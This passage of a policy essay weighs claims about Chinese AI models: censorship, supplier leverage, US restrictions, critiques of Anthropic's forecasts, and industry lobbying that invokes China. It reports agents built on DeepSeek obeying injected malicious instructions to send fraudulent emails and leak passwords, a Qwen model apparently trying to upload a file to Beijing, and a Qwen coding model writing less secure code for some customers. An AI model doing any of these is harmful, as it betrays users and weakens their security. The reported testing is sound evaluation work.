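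The measured effect is moderate for Americans who ask about Chinese politics in English and considerably larger for the millions who speak Chinese at home. Ozerov also found official terms in routine work, where a user would not think to look for them. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted wording that describes Taiwan as part of China. None of these tests measures whether American readers come to believe what the models write.

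The main objection is that anyone can change an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Perplexity did this with R1. More recently, Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by Alibaba. Interpretic asked the model 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and another AI model counted 98 censored answers before the edit and 4 after it, the news site anoni.net reports in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). Interpretic publishes the edited version itself. In the English edition, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the site adds that by November 1 it had found no outside replication. Ozerov tested several retrained Qwen models. Some leaned less toward Beijing, but the original lean could still appear.

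So a company with engineers can remove most of the censorship, but people who just install the app cannot. They may also face a second layer of censorship, because the company that runs the app can filter the model's answers on its own servers.

### Leverage

A supplier's power over its customers depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on. An open model's weights are a file of numbers, and a copy on an American server does not send anything to China by itself. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on rented cloud chips without using DeepSeek's servers. Many warnings overlook this. Geopolitical Monitor, for example, calls the potential for surveillance and transnational repression "immense" because Chinese open models passed American ones in their share of worldwide downloads in 2025, by 17.1 to 15.7 percent.

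| What a Chinese supplier might do | If people use its app or servers | If they run the weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and files | Yes | No, unless the model can reach the internet and sends them |
| Change answers or cut off access | Yes, at any time | No, the downloaded copy keeps working |
| Slant answers through training | Yes | Yes, until somebody retrains the model |
| Hide harmful behavior in the model | Yes | Possibly, and users may not detect it |
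| Refuse to share the next version | Yes | Yes |

Internet access matters because many companies now use models as agents that open files and run programs. In October 2026 Nick Frosst of the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to Beijing during a test. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, calls this result rare. Cohere sells competing models, and there may be an innocent explanation, for instance that Qwen had learned from programs written for Alibaba's own servers. Whatever the explanation, a company can guard against such uploads by running the model offline or blocking unknown addresses.

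Hidden behavior would be harder to guard against. Hirundo, a company that repairs open models, had a small Qwen coding model write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the instructions. Hirundo then attacked the programs and could break into 70 percent of those written for a US defense contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. Almost half of the programs written for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed every user's private data, compared with about a third of those written for a neutral customer.

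If this difference was planted, Chinese developers could weaken American software without having access to it. Hirundo says it does not know whether anyone intended the gap, and it tested only one model on one task, chosen from eleven because the gap there was widest. The programs written for the neutral customer were often insecure too. An American buyer would be wise to test the code whichever model wrote it.

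Ordinary security flaws may be a bigger problem than sabotage. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had inserted into their work. Some sent fraudulent emails or gave away passwords. Any criminal could exploit this weakness as easily as the Party could.

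Sources also disagree about how many Americans depend on Chinese models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) puts Qwen's downloads at over 3 billion and names Airbnb and Uber among its users. *Chinesische KI-Modelle gewinnen im Ausland an Beliebtheit* (陈, 2026), published on a Chinese state website, reports that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was 14 times that of American ones in late July. OpenRouter's customers shop around for low prices, and the figure excludes everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of the market.

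Even heavy use gives a supplier little leverage if customers can leave. The San Francisco start-up Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026 because Claude had cost it more than its entire staff. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers, but it sends their requests through an internal gateway that can switch between models. Both companies could presumably switch back, though they would pay more. A threat from Beijing would be more serious if low Chinese prices had driven other suppliers out of business, or if a customer had built its operations in a Chinese-run data center. In the data center case, the middle column of the table would apply to everything the customer did there.

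Chinese state media dismiss the argument as protectionism. 任 (2026), in *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf*, writes that Western warnings about privacy and security are meant to scare people away from affordable products and shield American companies. American companies do gain when customers avoid Chinese models, but that doesn't change where DeepSeek stores its chats, which anyone can read in its privacy policy.

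### What the United States has restricted

American restrictions so far mainly cover what governments themselves use. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. In that December's defense policy act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off its systems. The House committee had asked for a broader ban, on federal purchases of any Chinese model, and for tighter export controls.

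For private users, the nearest precedent is TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger to users' data, and did not rely on the government's other concern, that Beijing might secretly shape what Americans watched. A ban on a Chinese chatbot would probably be easier to defend in court if it were also based on the danger to users' data. That reason would be hard to use against a model that an American company downloads and runs on its own computers, as companies such as Airbnb can do with Qwen.

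## The objection that the argument is speculative

The more serious claims, that the Party could coerce the US government or rule Americans, rest mostly on forecasts, whereas anyone can check where DeepSeek stores its users' chats. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist quoted earlier, thinks the people making these forecasts no longer notice how much they assume. About two weeks after Anthropic published its 2028 paper, he wrote in his newsletter, ChinAI, that it read like religious dogma, by which he means confidence in opinions that do not rest on facts.

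He attacks seven assumptions:

1. Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so only what governments do in that time will decide the contest.
2. Armies and economies will take up new AI capabilities almost immediately.
3. If Chinese models are close to American ones, China will put them to better use.
4. The world faces only two possible futures, one with democratic AI and one with authoritarian AI.
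5. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview, the Party would have been the first to get a tool for breaking into American infrastructure.
6. Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation of American models.
7. A close race discourages companies from developing AI responsibly.

His answers vary in strength. The second and third assumptions concern how fast technology spreads, which is the subject of his own research, and he thinks history contradicts both. He partly accepts the fifth, but doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month than in all of 2025. Ding reads Mozilla's account of that work as evidence that many of its systems were already fairly hard to break into.

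He responds to the claim about distillation mostly by criticizing Anthropic for making it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books, so he thinks it is badly placed to complain about copying. It may be, but that does not show that Chinese laboratories could keep up without distillation. He disputes the seventh assumption by citing a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous in some conditions and less dangerous in others. Anthropic's claim is about the gap between the leader and the follower, so a result about the number of competitors does not settle it.

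### The two-year deadline

In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's May 2026 paper uses 2028, and Ding asks what changed. He writes that people have been telling him AGI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017.

The forecast has slipped less than he suggests. In January 2026 Amodei put powerful AI one or two years off, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, and Anthropic says in its paper only that it expects such systems by 2028, which allows for their arrival in 2027. Still, the expected date moved back by about a year over a year, so it came no closer. When Ding made a similar remark that January, he added that "technology forecasting is very difficult". The same difficulty applies to his own expectation that AI will take a decade or more to change the balance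 of power.

Which policies make sense depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If it does so within two years, export controls that hold China back for two years could decide the contest. If it takes ten years, China has time to develop its own advanced chips, and suppliers have time to reorganize so that future controls cannot reach them. Ding worries that the controls speed up both. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. That shows China would have tried to develop its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder.

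Ding also accuses Anthropic of using a deadline to justify drastic action now, much as some Christians use the nearness of the end times. A reader of the newsletter answered that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Ding does mention it, and points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI. But one early experiment is weak evidence of how long AI will need so much supervision.

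### Only two futures

Anthropic calls its two scenarios hypothetical and uses them to show what policy can change. In one, tight controls give the United States a large lead, and in the other, loose controls result in a close race. Ding calls this a false choice and thinks several other futures are more likely, though he does not describe them.

Other futures are possible. China might catch up despite tighter US controls, by using its own chips or more efficient methods. American companies might pull ahead even if Washington loosened the controls, since they have much more money and compute. The two governments might also agree to slow down together. The first possibility matters most for Americans worried about Chinese hackers, because a policy that relied on a US lead would then leave power grids and hospitals exposed.

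Ding also doubts that the world will divide neatly into American AI and Chinese AI, and Anthropic's own paper contains evidence for his view. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. When the two countries' systems are this mixed, each government has some leverage over the other's industry. But the Party can control a finished product without controlling all of its parts. For example, DeepSeek could store its users' chats in China whatever chips it used.

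### From parity to repression around the world

Anthropic summarizes its second scenario as one in which authoritarian governments shape the world's rules for AI and the best models automate mass repression. Ding's "big leap" is from a China that merely keeps pace to that outcome. For AI to bring Chinese-style repression to another country, that country's government has to want it, obtain the systems, make them work, and overcome any courts, legislators and voters who object. Anthropic's evidence is that Chinese technology has helped rulers abroad stifle dissent, but those rulers were already autocrats.

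Ding finds the same mistake in American officials' expectation in the 1990s that the internet would spread democracy. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who call it "soft-technological determinism", roughly the idea that a technology pushes every society that adopts it in the same political direction. Jack Goldsmith's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes President Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner, who called the internet "a force for the promotion of democracy" because dictatorships depend on controlling information. Clinton said in 2000 that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. American commentators predicted that the Party was bringing about its own downfall by letting in satellite television and the internet, as CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism* recalls, but the Party adapted both to its own purposes.

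*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) examines New IP, a new basic protocol for the internet that the Chinese company Huawei proposed in 2019 to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The Financial Times reported that the protocol would include tracking features and a "shut up command" for blocking communications, and that it would build authoritarianism into the network. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

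The two scholars doubt that the proposal's purpose was repression. China already controlled its internet through licenses, state-run connection points, real-name registration and rules that make companies liable for what users post, so it had little need for a new protocol. The agency works by consensus, and no country has to adopt its standards. The scholars find it equally plausible that the proposal was meant to serve China's industrial plans and Huawei's commercial interests, which it closely matched. Some of the security features did trouble them, however, and they call China's human rights record substandard.

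They also describe two other alarms about the same agency. In 2012 an American regulator warned that a treaty conference could give the United Nations "unprecedented powers over the Internet". The resulting treaty was weaker, and fewer than half of the member states signed it. Ten years later, commentators described the contest between a Russian and an American to lead the agency as a battle for the internet's future, and the American won easily.

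How Chinese technology is used depends a great deal on the buyer. In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz attribute China's influence both to what China promotes and to what attracts other governments to it. They reject the idea that China simply exports its values along with its cables and data centers.

This history weakens the claim that Chinese AI products would turn free countries into authoritarian ones. It does not reassure people in China, because it also shows that a determined government can use a supposedly liberating technology for control. It also has little bearing on the use of force, since a country cannot decline a cyberattack on its power grid as it can a Huawei standard. The determinism objection is therefore much stronger against Anthropic and Andreessen, who expect the Party's methods to spread through trade, than against Aschenbrenner, who fears defeat in war.

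### Treating China as one actor

Much of the debate treats "China" as a single actor with a single plan. People say, for example, that China has kept its access to advanced chips, but smugglers brought chips in, technology companies bought versions just inside the legal limits, and ministries invested in domestic industry, each for their own reasons. Americans helped too. Nvidia designed chips to fall inside the limits, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic places that case under a heading about how the Party stays competitive.

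The Chinese government does not always seize technological advantages either. Some Western supporters of genetic enhancement expected it to push ahead with engineering human embryos, but after the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The phrase "America leads" is just as imprecise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with one another for chips and customers, often more directly than any of them competes with Alibaba, and the US government does not own their models.

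The full argument depends on the Party directing the AI that Chinese companies build. Judging that step requires knowing how quickly the Party could take over a company's researchers, models and computers, and when it would want to. Guesses differ widely, and good evidence is scarce.

The shorthand of "one Chinese plan" has a reasonable defense. Companies pay taxes to their home country, obey its laws and supply its army, so governments care which companies get chips. Transformer noted that in January 2026 Beijing reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, permission it could have refused. A government with that much control over purchases could probably also demand a company's best model in a crisis. So it is careless to speak of one Chinese plan today, but the description might become accurate once AI is powerful enough for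 the Party to want it for itself.

### How decisive a lead would be

Writers claim that a lead in AI could bring a decisive advantage far more often than they examine how it would. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as a precedent and names some ways a leader in AI might defeat a nuclear arsenal. Finnveden and colleagues assume a government that already dominates the world. Neither account shows how a leader would overcome the actual forces of a country like the United States.

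The roughly 400 land-based nuclear missiles that the United States keeps ready illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an attacker with far better AI had a 99 percent chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 400 would be 0.99 to the 400th power, or about 2 percent, and the attacker would still have to deal with submarines and bombers. But if a single hack could disable the system that carries the launch orders, the missiles would fail together, and the chance might be far higher. The actual chance depends on particular weaknesses in sensors and command systems, most of them secret. The attacker would also have to risk its own survival on a plan it could never fully test.

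A smaller advantage, such as better factories, targeting or intelligence, might still help China win a war over Taiwan or make Washington back down in a crisis, even while nuclear weapons continued to protect American territory.

### What the five steps multiply to

Outright rule requires all five steps of the full argument, from China catching up in AI to the Party using its power without anyone being able to stop it. If each step has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the result is about 33 percent, so two people who disagree fairly modestly about every step can reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

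These numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured the chance of any step. The result also depends on how many steps one divides the story into. Ten steps at 80 percent each give a combined chance of 11 percent, even if they describe the same events as the five steps.

The words "given the ones before it" make a large difference. Suppose someone gives China a 10 percent chance of reaching superintelligence years before anyone else and, asked separately, gives the Party a 10 percent chance of ever gaining power over people across the United States. Multiplying the two gives 1 percent. But the second figure is an average over all scenarios, including those in which China has no such lead. With that lead, the chance might be 80 percent, and the product would be 8 percent. A critic can make a real danger look negligible by multiplying unconditional chances, or by forgetting that the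 same outcome might come about in some other way.

Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can never be more likely than either alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. A scenario about AI with drones, hackers and a date can persuade readers in the same way, even though every detail is one more thing that has to come true.

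### What fast progress changes

Since 2024, most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey dated December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

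Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. On FrontierMath, respondents expected AI to score 40 percent, and it scored 40.7. The large miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking skills that could be used against American infrastructure. Respondents expected 62 percent, and AI scored 82.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Anthropic's two-year forecast is also late by up to a year, it would take two to three years to come true. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, it could take up to six. So the joke that AGI is always two years away is now a poor reason to ignore the technology, and Ding's objection to the deadline is much weaker. He has a stronger case about the effects of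 AI on society. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment and economic output by now.

Predictions about politics have a weaker record than predictions about AI capability. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people found extreme, has been fairly accurate about the technology, which Todd says has advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. But one of the scenario's authors has acknowledged that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts.

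Fast progress in AI, such as higher scores in mathematics, is not evidence that only two futures are possible, or that Chinese parity would lead to repression in countries with working courts and elections. It also does not show that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, because that depends on the gap between the two countries, and both can advance quickly without the gap growing. The objection that the argument treats China as one actor does get weaker as AI improves, since the Party will have more reason to take control of what Chinese companies build.

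### Acting without proof

Supporters of the argument can accept a low probability and still call for strong measures. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one is much lower than 3 percent, and a permanent dictatorship would be far worse than a fire. If the danger is real, it could also be too late to act by the time it is obvious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the moment before a tsunami when the sea draws back and most people on the beach carry on as before.

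Governments can be slow to regulate AI. Shakeel Hashim notes in Transformer that California passed SB 53, a fairly mild AI transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. If powerful AI is one or two years away, a law that takes that long will come too late. Hashim argues that Amodei's dire warnings are easy to dismiss as hype because Amodei proposed starting with transparency rules and adding binding ones later.

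The tsunami comparison is better at showing that powerful AI is coming than at showing who will control it. It also makes precaution look easy, since leaving a beach takes little effort. A policy aimed at China can create dangers of its own. If it lowered the chance of dictatorship from 3 percent to 2 but raised the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by one percentage point, nobody would be safer. Ding says, for example, that tighter chip controls could damage cooperation with China on AI safety, which might one day depend on chips that let each side check what the other is doing.

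The amount of proof needed to justify a precaution therefore depends on its other effects. Repairing the software that runs power grids and hospitals would protect Americans from Chinese and Russian hackers and ordinary criminals, so it would be worth paying for even if Ding were right on all seven points. Racing to build superintelligence before China does is much harder to justify on a small probability, because the race is itself dangerous and most of its promised benefit depends on a lead being decisive.

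## The objection that the China threat is a political frame serving American companies

Ding objects that the warnings about China assume too much. Other critics argue that American companies promote these warnings because doing so helps them win government contracts, avoid regulation and hold back competitors.

### Who built the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known version of this case in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's central claim, that the story of the US and China competing to dominate the world through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race requires both sides to be trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes AI as a contest for lasting dominance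 is in the West. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies, and many people who promote the story of a race with China profit from it through their investments or looser rules.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could plausibly give the leader the kind of permanent advantage that Aschenbrenner fears, but he objects to Americans describing China as already racing toward it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise calls the story of a race to AGI "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that the story could bring about the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that China may feel compelled to start racing even if it is not doing so now.

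Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story back to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying in the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

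These episodes are good evidence that companies used the fear of China, but weaker evidence that they created it. American officials had read the Chinese government's plan for themselves. The article also accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. Aschenbrenner may be one of them, although he started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Someone who believed his forecast would probably make the same investments, but they will also pay off if the government builds what he recommended.

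The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Amadori and colleagues work for Conjecture and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence.

### The threat as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He agrees that AI creates national security problems, but says deregulation would solve them only if three things are true: rules slow companies down considerably, the extra speed from removing them produces a lasting lead, and that lead is worth more to national security than the oversight the country gave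 up.

Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so he expects any lead gained by skipping safety work to disappear quickly. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also thinks unregulated models would give hostile governments better tools for disinformation and give small groups access to biological weapons.

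His first point also weakens the fear that China will pull ahead permanently, since Americans could presumably copy Chinese advances just as quickly. His second point has the least support. He notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation covers environmental rules, and the effects of limits on car exhaust are a poor guide to how a law on frontier models would affect innovation.

How much a rule helps China depends on its design. Suppose American models are six months ahead and a new law delays each release by a month for testing. If companies can keep developing their next models during the tests, the lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If development has to stop during each test, they lose another month with every generation, and the lead is gone after six generations.

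American lobbying campaigns have left out such distinctions. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. In March 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House and tied every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules for training data.

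That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lawfare quotes advertisements for the ban that said "we can't let China get the upper hand", and a lobbyist who warned that separate state laws would slow the country in its race with China. Ryan Hass of Brookings says that the Trump administration often cites the race as a reason to limit regulation. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, said on Robert Wright's NonZero podcast that the easiest way for a company to avoid regulation is to say "But China!" The argument does not always work, however. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

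### The Build American AI campaign

The AI industry has also taken its message about China to voters. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million network called Leading the Future. NonZero puts Brockman's share at $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also backs the network. It is centered on a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". One of its ads in Texas called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad did not mention AI and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China".

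Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, does not have to name its donors. Its organizers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, much of it to argue for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering to pay influencers to spread the group's message about China. One offer was $5,000 for a single TikTok video. Lorenz learned of the campaign when SM4, the agency running it, invited her to take part, and several other creators confirmed the details. Long excerpts from her article appear in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

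The campaign began with family and lifestyle influencers, mostly with left-leaning audiences, who praised American AI while talking about their daily lives. In the second phase, the agency wanted them to talk about China. A sample script had the influencer say that if China beat the United States in AI, "it could mean that China gets personal data from me and my kids", add that China might take American jobs, and end with "I'm Team USA!!!" An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the aim was to change public debate subtly by presenting Chinese progress as a serious risk to Americans' safety. Some creators turned the offers down because they disliked the focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

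Lorenz named two influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, who labeled their posts as advertisements without revealing that Build American AI was behind them. In the passages she quoted, both women said that America should build or lead in AI, and neither mentioned China. Their posts are therefore evidence of the missing disclosure but not of the China message, for which the evidence is the script and what the agency's employee said.

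OpenAI and Palantir both denied involvement. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-funded", but of the three, only Andreessen Horowitz gave money as a company. The donors linked to OpenAI and Palantir are individuals, and one of them, Lonsdale, now runs a venture capital firm.

The script describes a real problem but gets its cause wrong. When a mother lets her children use DeepSeek's app today, their data goes to China, even though American models are ahead. If the family uses no Chinese apps, a better Chinese model would not by itself give Beijing their data. Hackers already steal such data, and better AI could help them. A privacy law would protect the family more directly than faster American AI development would.

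The group has since moved on to the dispute over data centers. In August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

### Accusations of disloyalty

Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, has invoked China to attack individual critics. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online discussion on the dangers of AI with two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts, one from Tsinghua University and the other from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Leamer wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" into an "anti innovation party". He also shared a post that accused a senator of endorsing America's surrender to China.

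In NonZero, Wright called this a form of McCarthyism, after the senator who accused Americans of communist sympathies in the 1950s. He acknowledged that Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired, and he does not expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists. But he thinks it corrupts debate to hint, without grounds, that someone is helping an enemy, and that such hints could make it risky for the many people of Chinese descent in the American technology industry to speak freely. Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the talk of an AI arms race is deeply racialized.

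Leamer's description of the institutions has some basis, because the Party has authority over Chinese universities. A listener has reason to ask what a Tsinghua professor is free to say about the Party. But the answer has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and the two Americans in the discussion also believe that it is.

People who oppose data centers near their homes have faced the same suspicion. In May 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that some of this opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was investing in a huge data center in Utah, said he had found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. Reporters for WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that one supposed cell was a political consultancy that had posted about the project online. The other was a nonprofit with a yearly income of about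 $200,000, which had changed little in a decade, although O'Leary had reportedly spoken of millions from the Party. Both groups denied working for the Chinese government.

The known facts fit a small and unsuccessful Chinese attempt to join the American debate over data centers, but they do not support the theory that China pays for the opposition. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers while posing as Americans. The posts drew little attention, and Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said the debate predated them. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told WNYC that he could not rule out secret payments but had not found much.

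### The reply from Chinese state media

Chinese newspapers have taken up the objection. Four weeks after Anthropic published its 2028 scenarios, Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of China's science ministry, responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article accuses Anthropic of three commercial aims: to make its own technology look better by describing Chinese models as copies, to have Washington weaken its competitors, and to win customers abroad with the government's help. It attributes the company's motive to price, saying Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as comparable ones from OpenAI and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

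All three accusations are plausible, since Anthropic's proposals would have those effects. But the reporters say they are "setting aside the merits" of the proposals, and they do not try to show that Chinese laboratories could do without American chips or distillation. The ministry that owns the newspaper wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, so it has as clear a stake in the dispute as Anthropic does.

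On the same day, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold Lorenz's findings and called the influencer campaign an extension of the US government's message. The Party-owned website groups an intelligence assessment, a congressional hearing and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek together as "threat inflation". It shows that the three use similar language but offers no evidence that anyone coordinated them. CAISI's results also depend on how DeepSeek's models behave, and other laboratories can repeat the tests.

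### What a motive can show

A warning from someone who stands to gain from it is weak evidence, because they might have given it even if the danger were not real. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese lead would endanger Americans, and that an AI company would warn of the danger with 90 percent probability if it were real and 80 percent if it were not. The company's warning should raise that person's estimate only to about 22 percent. The company's motive is a reason to ignore most of the warning, but not to lower the estimate below 20 percent. A critic who calls the danger false needs evidence about China or AI.

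Speakers with different interests also draw opposite conclusions from the competition with China.

| Speaker | Message about China | What the speaker wants | What the speaker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | China could gain AI superiority | Few rules, set in Washington | Lower costs for its donors' companies |
| OpenAI | Autocratic AI built under the Party could prevail | More data centers, looser copyright rules, more government use of AI | Cheaper training and more customers |
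| Anthropic | The Party could close the gap | Chip controls and binding rules for frontier laboratories | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls | Sales in China |
| Chinese state media | American companies exaggerate the threat | Fewer restrictions on Chinese AI | Chips and foreign customers for Chinese companies |

Companies' financial interests do not always favor warnings about China, as Nvidia's interest in selling chips there shows. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) traced tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X, who were probably paid through the marketing company Urban Legend. Some praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Most did not disclose a sponsor, but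 one that did identified it as Build American AI. The links do not reveal who paid for the posts about Nvidia, but they show that readers may be seeing paid messages on both sides of the chip debate.

Amodei is the clearest exception to the claim that people raise the China threat to escape regulation. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, he called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan to regulate the industry. In "Part 2", published that November, he outlined a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

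Amodei believes that each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, so the plan's wait of two or three months could use up much of a lead that Anthropic itself measures in months. A company that raised the Chinese threat just to avoid regulation would have no reason to propose this plan.

But the plan could still serve Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, and had argued for disciplining them through lawsuits over harmful products instead of a system of government approval. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell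 shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. If every American laboratory has to wait, the leading one keeps its advantage. Large companies can also afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones.

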